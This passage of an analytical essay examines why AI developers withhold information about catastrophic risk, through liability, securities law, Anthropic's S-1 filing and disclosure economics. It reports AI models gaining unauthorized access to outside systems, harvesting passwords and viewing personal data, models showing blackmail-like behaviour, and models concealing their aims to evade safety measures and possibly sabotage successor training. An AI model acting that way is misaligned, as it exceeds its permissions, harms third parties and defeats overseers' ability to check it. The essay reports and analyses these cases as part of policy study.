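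Silence is also hard to maintain once a lawsuit begins. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, including emails, chat messages and test results. Companies may withhold confidential conversations with their lawyers, but they cannot hide a test result merely by sending it to a lawyer. They must also preserve documents once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Tobacco companies' internal papers came out largely through litigation, decades after the industry began to dispute the dangers of smoking.

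State investigators can demand documents before suing, as Bonta did with a subpoena on September 30. He complains that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a determined company can delay disclosure, although his investigators did learn about the 80 incidents.

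Documents and inside accounts can also reach the public without court proceedings. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report about a person who allegedly killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the person's account, and alarmed employees had recommended that the company intervene, but it decided not to. A plaintiff could use the report to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, even though the company never announced it.

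### A worked example

Whether silence pays depends largely on how likely the documents are to come out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that one of its models will cause an accident and that the victims would claim $5 billion. If it has said nothing about the danger, it expects to lose the lawsuit half the time. If it has warned publicly, the plaintiffs can quote the warning, and it expects to lose 60% of the time. The expected cost is the chance of an accident times the chance of losing times the damages:

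- Silent: 2% × 50% × $5 billion = $50 million
- Warned: 2% × 60% × $5 billion = $60 million

So far silence saves $10 million. But suppose that if documents showing what the company knew surfaced, the court would add $5 billion in punitive damages, doubling the total. That is about the most the company should expect, since the US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that when compensation is already large, punitive damages of the same size may be the most the Constitution allows. If the chance that the documents surface is *q*, the silent company's expected cost becomes $50 million × (1 + *q*). This equals $60 million, the expected cost of speaking, when *q* is 20%, so silence is cheaper only if the company thinks the chance is lower.

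The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. The documents would probably increase the plaintiffs' chance of winning as well as the award. If they raised the silent company's chance of losing from 50% to 60%, its expected cost would be $120 million if they surfaced and $50 million otherwise. Silence would then be cheaper only if the documents had less than about a 14% chance of surfacing.

A warning might also prevent some accidents by making customers more careful or attracting outside researchers who find the fault. If it cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.6%, the company that warned would expect to pay $48 million, and silence would cost more even if no document surfaced.

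Other assumptions favour silence. A warning might prompt lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have brought, including suits like the nonprofits', which can be filed before any accident. An executive may also care more about bad press that is sure to come this year than about a possible verdict in ten years. Neither calculation includes claims by shareholders, who can sue a company that misleads them about its risks.

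The example suggests that developers sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents because they are unlikely to be able to hide them. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July attack, so OpenAI had little reason to expect it to stay secret. Developers can much more easily conceal a test failure that no outsider witnessed.

### Which silences liability could explain

If developers mainly fear lawsuits, we should expect them to be vaguer about their own products than about AI in general. A prediction that AI might destroy civilization would be of little use to the victim of a particular accident, but the victim's lawyer would look for a statement that a named model can escape its test environment, with a date and a probability. We should also expect developers to avoid detailed promises about safety, because a plaintiff can compare them with what the company did.

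Much of the record fits the liability explanation. Altman told the Security Council that people could lose control of the future to AI, but did not say which OpenAI system might cause that. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, the company's spokesperson answered with general remarks about risks and safeguards. If Bonta's numbers are comparable, OpenAI publicly reported about a third of its loss-of-control incidents.

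Other disclosures are harder to reconcile with a fear of lawsuits. OpenAI identified Astra as potentially dangerous in August, before any publicly known accident involving it. Anthropic told the public that its models had hacked three organizations. Fear of lawsuits also cannot explain the differences between companies. Google and Anthropic face the same California law, but Anthropic has been far more open about extreme risks. Google has more money to lose, which may make its lawyers more cautious, but OpenAI and Meta also differ in ways that wealth does not explain.

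Liability is a poor explanation for silence about the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, further damages make no difference to its owners. Nobody would be alive to file a lawsuit after human extinction. Fear of lawsuits should therefore be strongest for serious accidents that the company could survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week.

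Saying when it would stop development exposes a company to a separate legal risk. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, which they said harmed paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A developer that promises to pause if its competitors do could give such plaintiffs evidence, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the conditions vague even if it sincerely wants to stop.

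Developers care about liability when they lobby. Munis (2026) reported that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit frontier developers' liability. Anthropic backed a competing bill that would require developers to publish safety plans, and told Fortune (2026) that legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for developers' silence, Anthropic would have had as much reason as OpenAI to want the protection in SB 3444.

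## Investors and securities law as an explanation

A developer can put off worrying about a lawsuit over an accident that has not happened, but it needs investors' money now. If talk of catastrophe drives investors away, the developer has a good reason to avoid the subject. People who make this argument often conflate the claim that investors punish such talk by paying less for the company's shares with the claim that securities law, the body of rules on selling shares and bonds, limits what a company can say about its dangers and when. The legal limits would apply even if investors did not care about extinction, so lawyers would still tell the company when to stay silent.

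### What makes a fact material

US securities law mostly concerns material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Such a fact would significantly change the "total mix" of available information.

Whether an uncertain event, such as an AI catastrophe, is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had falsely denied holding merger talks. A 1% chance of an accident that bankrupts a company worth $1.5 trillion costs its shareholders an expected $15 billion, so a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it.

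Whether an omission is material also depends on the "total mix" of information already available to investors. Amodei's 25% estimate is public, so investors miss little if Anthropic leaves it out of a filing. A failed safety test known only inside the company is more likely to be material.

### Silence and half-truths

A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements about material facts and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but it does not forbid silence. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones.

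The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a heavy, high-sulphur kind. The UN's shipping agency had adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors. In February 2018 it revealed that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this fuel had shrunk, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investment fund, sued, arguing that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the trend.

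The Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if another regulation required the company to speak. They have to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them only that he had dessert. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out information that SEC regulations require.

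An AI developer can therefore face more legal risk by talking about safety than by saying nothing about it. If it never mentions its safety tests, staying silent about one that a model failed is a pure omission. If it has assured investors that its models pass rigorous tests, the same silence may make that assurance a half-truth.

A warning can also be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook had told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. A developer whose models have already broken into other people's computers could therefore face a similar lawsuit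 if it tells investors only that this might happen.

### Registration statements

The law is much stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, usually on the SEC's Form S-1, which includes the prospectus given to investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement omits a material fact that the rules required it to include, even if the company said nothing misleading on the subject. The Supreme Court pointed to this difference in *Macquarie*.

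Section 11 is also easier to use because investors do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Investors can sue the executives who signed the registration statement, the directors, and the banks that sold the shares, although these defendants can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

Damages can be very large. Suppose a company sells 980 million shares at $83, as Anthropic did in November 2026, and the price falls to $60 when a danger it should have disclosed becomes public. Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $23 per share, or about $22.5 billion in total, less any part of the fall that the defendants can show had another cause.

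SEC regulations require companies to include a section on risk factors, the material things that make the investment risky. Companies must explain how each risk affects them, but they do not have to estimate its probability. The regulations discourage warnings that could apply to any company.

### Publicity around an offering

The Securities Act also limits what a company can say outside the registration statement. Before filing, it may not offer its shares to the public, and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in them. After filing but before the statement takes effect, the company can promote the shares in person, but written offers must generally take the form of a prospectus. Some restrictions last for about 25 days after the sale. If a company breaks the rules, buyers may be able to demand their money back.

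One exception lets a company publish a short notice that it plans an offering. Anthropic (2026) used it on June 1 to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The company wrote that it had not set a price or the number of shares and that the sale would depend on market conditions, and it cited the rule that allows such notices. Anthropic's notice of the public filing on October 26 gave little more detail. Another exception covers most statements a company makes more than 30 days before filing, if they do not mention the offering.

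The rules on what companies may say around a public offering are meant to stop them from promoting their shares. Even a warning about human extinction could count as promotion, because statements about AI risk often describe how powerful AI will soon be, which could interest investors. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise executives to say less about the technology altogether. An executive's remarks must also be consistent with the prospectus. In 2004, after *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders during the company's offering, Google added the text of the interview to its registration statement.

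Amodei does not seem to have followed such advice very strictly. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* 44 days before Anthropic's public filing and spoke to the UN Security Council 33 days before it. Both dates were outside the 30-day period, but he may not have known they would be, since in September the news site The State of AI expected the filing in about three weeks. He published the second part of the essay in November, when the restrictions certainly applied. If the restrictions silenced Anthropic, they affected its official spokespeople more than its chief executive. The company's general reply to Coxon's resignation would fit this, although companies often answer criticism in general terms.

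### Why prospectuses contain long, general warnings

The incentives shift toward disclosure in a registration statement. Investors sue over risks that a company left out, and almost never because it warned them too much. Adding another page of risks takes little effort, and the warnings also protect a company's optimistic statements. A 1995 law shields many predictions by listed companies if they come with meaningful cautions. The law does not cover initial public offerings, but courts may still reject a complaint about a forecast that came with a specific warning.

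Precise warnings are legally riskier for a company than vague ones. A statement that AI "could" cause serious harm is hard to prove false. A stated probability is an opinion, and the company would not be liable merely because it turned out to be wrong, but investors could ask whether its executives believed the number and what they had left out about its basis. A promise to stop development after a particular test result would be riskier still.

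Securities law should lead companies to name every danger in their filings and report incidents that have already happened, but rarely to estimate a probability or commit to stopping.

### Anthropic's S-1

After Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would describe a possible end of civilization as a risk factor. By late September, Reuters had seen an early draft with 80 pages of risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026).

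The public version was longer. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported about 94 pages of risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But the second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, so the length may reflect lawyers' current habits as much as the dangers of AI.

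The table sorts the main passages by the six levels of detail. It also draws on *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and on a commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Level | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Mechanism | People could misuse AI for cyberattacks or in biology; misaligned or self-preserving systems could do harm "at scale" |
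| Own models | Four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems; Anthropic's models are among those that have shown behaviour resembling blackmail |
| Probability | Nolan, Mills and Ortutay report no figure |
| Plan | A safety policy and, according to Mowshowitz, outside evaluators working within the company |
| Stopping condition | According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry |

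The sentence about existential risk is more guarded than the headlines suggest. Nolan reports that Anthropic presented the danger as a concern people have, including some "within our organization". It saw the danger particularly in AI systems that people misuse, copy or turn into weapons, or that are "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Anthropic did not say who would allow this, although it is one of the few companies that decide how much autonomy such systems get. Hubinger had been blunter in September, when he said that "we" believe AI could kill everyone.

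The passages on misalignment are more specific. Anthropic explained that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If the models misbehaved, they could weaken that research, add security flaws to Anthropic's systems or affect the training of later models. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Together, these statements suggest that if a model helps to build its successor and hides its faults, the people checking the successor may not notice. Anthropic did not explain how this could lead to a catastrophe.

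The S-1's account of the break-ins is its most concrete part. Anthropic had told the public in July that three of its models had hacked outside organizations, and the S-1 reported four. In one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more passwords, changed the system's settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to avoid oversight. The company reported all this as fact rather than possibility, as a careful lawyer would advise after the Facebook case.

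The insurance passage, which the four nonprofits quoted in their lawsuit, belongs at the lowest level, naming the risk, because it conveys the size of the harm but gives no mechanism or probability. It is still unusually useful to shareholders, who learn that the company might have to pay for a disaster without insurance. Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any developer could cause a political backlash against all of them.

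A week later, in an amendment filed on November 2, Anthropic was more specific, telling investors that "we may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and meeting it could trigger additional safety rules. The statement concerns the company's own models and gives a rough date, but it does not set a condition for stopping development, because additional rules are not a pause. Securities law helps explain the update, since a registration statement must be accurate on the day it takes effect.

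### Whether the S-1 is candid

Mills called the S-1 "an unusually candid warning" about a technology that its maker admits may become harder to control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the disclosures as unusually exhaustive. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

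Mills and Mowshowitz judged the S-1 by different standards. Mills compared it with other companies' prospectuses, which do not usually discuss human extinction. Mowshowitz has followed Anthropic closely for years and was writing for readers who already knew what its staff say elsewhere. Compared with those statements, the S-1 is a retreat on some points. Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, but in the S-1 Anthropic warned only that its models' abilities "may" advance faster than its safety measures.

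Mowshowitz also noticed a change in how Anthropic described recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. In June, Anthropic had published an essay on how such AI might escape human control. By his reading, the S-1 makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The two positions are compatible, since a company can need something dangerous, but anyone who read only the business plan would learn little about why Anthropic had been worried in June.

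The State of AI argued that Anthropic could talk about extinction with little consequence until its officers and directors had to sign a legal document about it. This is partly right, but most of the legal risk lay in leaving extinction out, because so many employees had already discussed it in public. The general warning is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The details about the break-ins are better evidence, because a false account of them could have led to a lawsuit.

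### SpaceX's filing

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing, or about 15% at most. By her count, they took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28%. SpaceX's 38 pages also had to cover the risks of its other businesses, including rocket launches and satellite internet.

Page count is poor evidence of silence, because investors can learn more from a frank paragraph than from several vague pages. But both companies sold shares in the same year under the same rules, which required them to describe their material risks and largely let them and their lawyers decide how much to write.

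### Whether investors punish warnings

In theory, the risk of extinction should have little effect on what investors will pay for one AI company rather than another, because a shareholder who expects AI to kill everyone cannot protect any savings by buying shares in a bank instead. But if investors thought there was a 5% chance that Anthropic would cause an accident that destroyed the company while leaving the economy intact, they might pay about 5% less for it. At a value of $1.5 trillion, that is $75 billion, and the November offering would have raised about $4 billion less.

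Investors therefore give a developer more reason to be vague about its own models than about catastrophic risk from AI in general. Fear of lawsuits would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone isn't enough to determine which matters more. The timing of the silence might be, because a company is always exposed to lawsuits but cares most about investors' opinions when it is about to raise money. If investors were the main reason for silence, developers should say less about risk before selling shares.

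Anthropic discussed AI risks openly while preparing to go public. It published *When AI builds itself* three days after confidentially submitting its draft S-1. While the SEC was reviewing the draft, the company disclosed break-ins by its models, and Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and warned that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. Anthropic may have had no choice about disclosing the break-ins, since it would have had to include them in the prospectus anyway, but nothing required Amodei to write about the swarm.

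Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but on November 18 it sold 980 million at $83 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the price rose when trading began the next day (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). SpaceX, whose list of risks was shorter, had raised $75 billion. In June, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the good of humanity against shareholders' profits, but the price shows no obvious sign of this.

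The investors who hesitated had more ordinary worries. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and mentioned uncertainty about competition and the size of the market. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher said the better time to buy a company's shares is often long after it goes public. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted the S-1 to show how much computing capacity Anthropic had secured for 2027 and 2028.

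This evidence counts against the idea that any mention of catastrophe drives investors away, but it does not prove that warnings have no effect on what investors will pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and growth like that could hide a sizeable discount for risk. Investors may also have taken the warnings as evidence of how powerful the product is. And they had read mostly general statements, along with accounts of a few incidents that did limited damage. They might have reacted very differently to a finding that Claude had a 5% chance of causing a disaster within two years.

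Anthropic still chose a more optimistic message when it spoke to investors directly. In the video for its road show, the series of presentations that a company gives to possible buyers, Amodei said, "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles." Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that he also said the company must manage the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business. This was a generic acknowledgement, and he had been much blunter at the Security Council in September. Viewers of the video could also read the S-1, but the difference in emphasis is what one would expect if he thought investors preferred optimism.

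### Altman on going public

OpenAI had also confidentially filed for an offering in June. In an interview published on September 12, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026, calling this an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how companies and governments could work together.

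Altman also called the risk of extinction unacceptable. When asked whether there was a 10% chance of it, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). He may simply have been uncertain, but an executive whose company plans to sell shares has another reason not to give a number, because investors could later compare it with the prospectus.

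If Altman meant what he said about the timing, he thought public shareholders would conflict with urgent safety work. This would support a version of the investor explanation in which the pressure comes after the listing, when a company that pauses a model has to explain the lost revenue every quarter. But companies postpone offerings for many reasons, and safety is a more attractive reason to give than doubts about the price.

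### The New York City comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, did use Anthropic's warnings against its offering. In mid-October, he wrote to Amodei asking him to pause it. Levine wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development first, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, serving more than 750,000 people, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's *New York City Comptroller Levine Writes to Anthropic's CEO* (2026). He argued that a catastrophic accident after the listing could make the share price fall sharply.

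Levine cited Amodei's call for developers to slow down and argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of Anthropic's offering, according to Eastmoney's *New York City Comptroller Asks Anthropic to Delay IPO* (2026). He also wanted Anthropic to respond fully and openly to the concerns it had raised itself, according to Wallstreetcn's *New York City Comptroller Urges Anthropic to Pause IPO*, which relayed a CNBC report.

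Anthropic had contacted Levine by October 16, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) noted. It had also just given the outside evaluator METR the same kind of access its employees have. Ten days later, it publicly filed its S-1. On November 2, Levine renewed his warning and complained about weak shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *New York's Comptroller Warns of Weakened Shareholder Rights in Anthropic Offering* (2026).

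The letter shows that frankness has a downside, because Levine used Amodei's own call for a slowdown against Anthropic. But the harm was small. New York City had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, about 0.003% of the pension funds' assets, and the offering went ahead. Levine objected that Anthropic was not acting on its warnings, not that it had made them. A company can answer that complaint by doing more about safety as well as by saying less.

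### After the listing

Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to silence Anthropic's leaders. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity controlled by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board. But Anthropic still needs money. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing over the next two decades, and Mowshowitz put its funds before the offering at $131 billion. If its revenue falls short, it will have to go back to investors, who can refuse to buy more shares whether or not they have votes.

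Google and Meta have been publicly traded for many years, and until recently both said far less about extreme risks than Anthropic or OpenAI did. This fits the theory that public shareholders and securities lawyers make companies cautious. But the difference could also be because Google and Meta are older, sell many products besides AI, and did not begin as organizations worried about AI safety.

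Anthropic's listing makes it possible to distinguish between these explanations, because its shareholders and legal duties will change while its history and much of its staff stay the same. Its first annual report will show whether it keeps the details about its own models. The SEC also usually publishes its letters to a company about a registration statement, and these could show whether Anthropic volunteered those details or SEC staff had to ask for them. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after the statement takes effect, so it will not publish Anthropic's letters before mid-December 2026.

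## Competition and reputation as an explanation

A developer that describes a danger in its own models may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet. But customers may also notice a company's silence and assume the worst, in which case the company gains nothing by keeping quiet. Competition can therefore explain silence only when something stops customers from making that assumption.

### Why silence should look bad

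*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to illustrate the problem. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The buyer cannot see inside but knows the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. A seller who announces "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who announces nothing must have an empty box. Sellers can foresee this, so every seller with any apples reveals how many. Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never return, the kind of seller with the most to gain from misleading them.

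*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe a company trying to persuade its regulator.

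Economists call this process unraveling. Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the others average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then gain by revealing theirs, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has no reason to reveal their grade.

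If AI developers were like these students, all but the least safe would publish their safety results. In fact the Future of Life Institute found that xAI and Z.ai published nothing about extreme risks. Unraveling depends on four conditions, and AI developers do not fully meet any of them:

- disclosure costs the company nothing;
- everyone knows that the company has the information;
- the company cannot lie;
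- the audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

### Disclosure that helps rivals

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unraveling stops if disclosure harms the company, for example by giving useful information to competitors. This harm must be separate from the bad impression the news makes, since silence makes a bad impression too.

Smith's simplified version of the model illustrates the effect. Companies' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and disclosing a score leaves a company worse off by 0.1. Companies below some threshold *T* stay silent, and audiences value them at their average score, *T*/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *T* − 0.1 = *T*/2, which makes *T* 0.2 and the value of a silent company 0.1. A company with a score of 0.15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05. If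 the loss from disclosing rises to 0.5, no company discloses.

In practice, disclosure costs differ between companies, and outsiders may not know how large they are. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models such costs and finds that whenever partial silence is a possible outcome, full disclosure fails a standard plausibility test.

Safety information can help an AI developer's rivals. They can learn what a model can do, and perhaps how to build one like it, from a detailed account of how it broke into a server. They can also copy a training method that makes models safer if the developer describes it. Competition can therefore lead developers to withhold good news about safety as well as bad. Smith notes that the effect of disclosure depends on how competitors respond. A company gains by announcing technical progress if this discourages competitors from investing, but it may lose by announcing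 strong demand for a product they all sell, because competitors will then produce more.

This explanation accounts for silence at only some of the six levels of detail. Rivals could learn something useful from a mechanism or a test result, but a developer's estimate of the probability of extinction would not help them build anything. A stopping condition would not help their engineers either, but their sales staff would learn from it when the developer might withdraw its product.

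Companies can also call something a trade secret merely because it is embarrassing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), an article about automated decision-making, argues that claims of trade secrecy can shield behaviour that harms the public interest. Such claims, like claims that security requires secrecy, are less convincing if the developer will not share the information privately with a regulator or outside evaluator.

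### Doubt about what the company knows

Companies also keep quiet about information that would be useless to competitors. One explanation in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is that outsiders often do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

Take the same safety scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and make disclosure free. Half the companies know their score. The other half have no estimate and no way of proving that they have none. Audiences judge a silent company by the average score of all silent companies, which are of two kinds:

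- Half of all companies have no estimate. Their average score is 0.5.
- Some companies know their score but hide it because it is below a threshold *T*. They make up *T*/2 of all companies, and their average score is *T*/2.

The average score of the silent companies is therefore:

(½ × ½ + *T*/2 × *T*/2) ÷ (½ + *T*/2) = (1 + *T*²) ÷ (2 + 2*T*)

A company at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average must equal *T*. That gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Companies that know their score is below 0.41 stay silent, and audiences treat every silent company as if its score were 0.41.

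In this example, about 71% of companies say nothing, and about 30% of those are hiding a bad score. Silence greatly benefits a company with a score of 0.05, because audiences treat it as eight times safer than it is. It hurts companies that have no estimate, because audiences rate them below their true average of 0.5.

The threshold falls as ignorance becomes a less believable reason for silence. Companies with an estimate stay silent below 0.24 if 10% of companies have none, and below 0.09 if 1% have none. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would therefore make silence less attractive, even if it did not require anyone to publish the results.

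An AI developer has no estimate of a danger when it has no result on the particular scenario that it would stand behind, even if it has thought about the danger. The company may not have run the test, the results may conflict, or nobody may have invented a good test. In September 2026, Altman replied that he did not know how anyone could estimate the risk of extinction. An executive with no estimate would say this, but an executive with an alarming estimate might say it too, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

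Dye's model works much less well for events that have already happened. A developer whose AI model has broken into another company's server cannot plausibly lack information about the break-in once investigators have written a report. Smith makes a similar distinction in finance. When managers clearly have the information, the costs of disclosure are the likelier reason for silence, while Dye's model suits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. Smith also cites a study that found managers sometimes refuse to answer questions on investor calls about amounts, places and times. The researchers attributed these refusals to a wish to protect commercial secrets, since the managers know the details.

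The model does not explain why a company would deliberately avoid testing its product. A company that tests in private can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so audiences treat the informed companies in the example as having an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the rest. Testing therefore benefits a company as long as bad results stay hidden. A company that avoids testing is more likely to be worried that lawyers will find the results later.

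A good reputation does not make a company more likely to speak either. If everyone already believes that Anthropic's models are safer than xAI's, Anthropic is expected to have better scores to disclose, but people will also think better of it when it is silent. Smith shows that these two effects cancel out exactly when scores follow a bell curve, so the chance of disclosure does not depend on the average everyone expects. A well-known good record therefore does not explain Anthropic's greater openness about extreme risks.

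Outside information can encourage companies to speak. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) found in a model of the stock market that public information can lead managers to disclose more rather than less. DeepSeek's risk policy, which followed Concordia AI's test, may be an example.

### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers tell the truth, which is reasonable if buyers can check a claim, for example by opening a box and counting the apples. Grossman recognised that some claims are too vague for anyone to verify. A doctor can prove having attended a particular medical school, but not being "the best ulcer doctor in the world".

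Many statements about AI safety resemble the doctor's boast. Outsiders can check whether a model broke into a server on a certain date, and an evaluator such as METR can repeat some tests of a model's abilities. But outsiders cannot check whether a model is "aligned", or whether a chief executive's honest estimate of the chance of disaster is 25% rather than 5% or 60%. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, so even a sincere statement about alignment could be wrong.

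Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as costless, non-binding communication whose truth nobody can enforce. It can still inform people if the speaker and the listener want similar things. A developer and its customers both want to avoid extinction, so a warning about extinction could be informative. Their interests differ when the developer is deciding whether to admit that a competitor's model is safer.

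Grossman had a partial solution for qualities that buyers cannot check. Drivers cannot inspect how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can tell when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty. If the warranty is less than full, rational buyers will suspect that the car is poorly built. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any damage its models cause. This would work for moderate accidents, but not for a catastrophe that cost more than the company owns.

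Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), pairs of people played a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, and senders, on average, predicted this accurately. This happened when players got no repeated feedback. Someone who buys apples every week soon learns what an unlabelled box contains, but nobody gets repeated feedback about catastrophes.

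According to Smith, however, managers publish gloomy earnings forecasts more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if they delay. Both reasons could apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed their AI models' hacks in July 2026 while preparing to sell shares.

### The claim that warnings are advertising

Some critics think AI companies have nothing to lose by talking about catastrophe, because the warnings sell the product through what they imply about the technology and the company.

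A warning that AI could destroy civilization implies that the technology is extremely powerful, and therefore worth buying. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio thinks a warning can be both true and an advertisement. Paris Marx, a technology critic, similarly argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping AI agents generate press coverage and impress potential investors.

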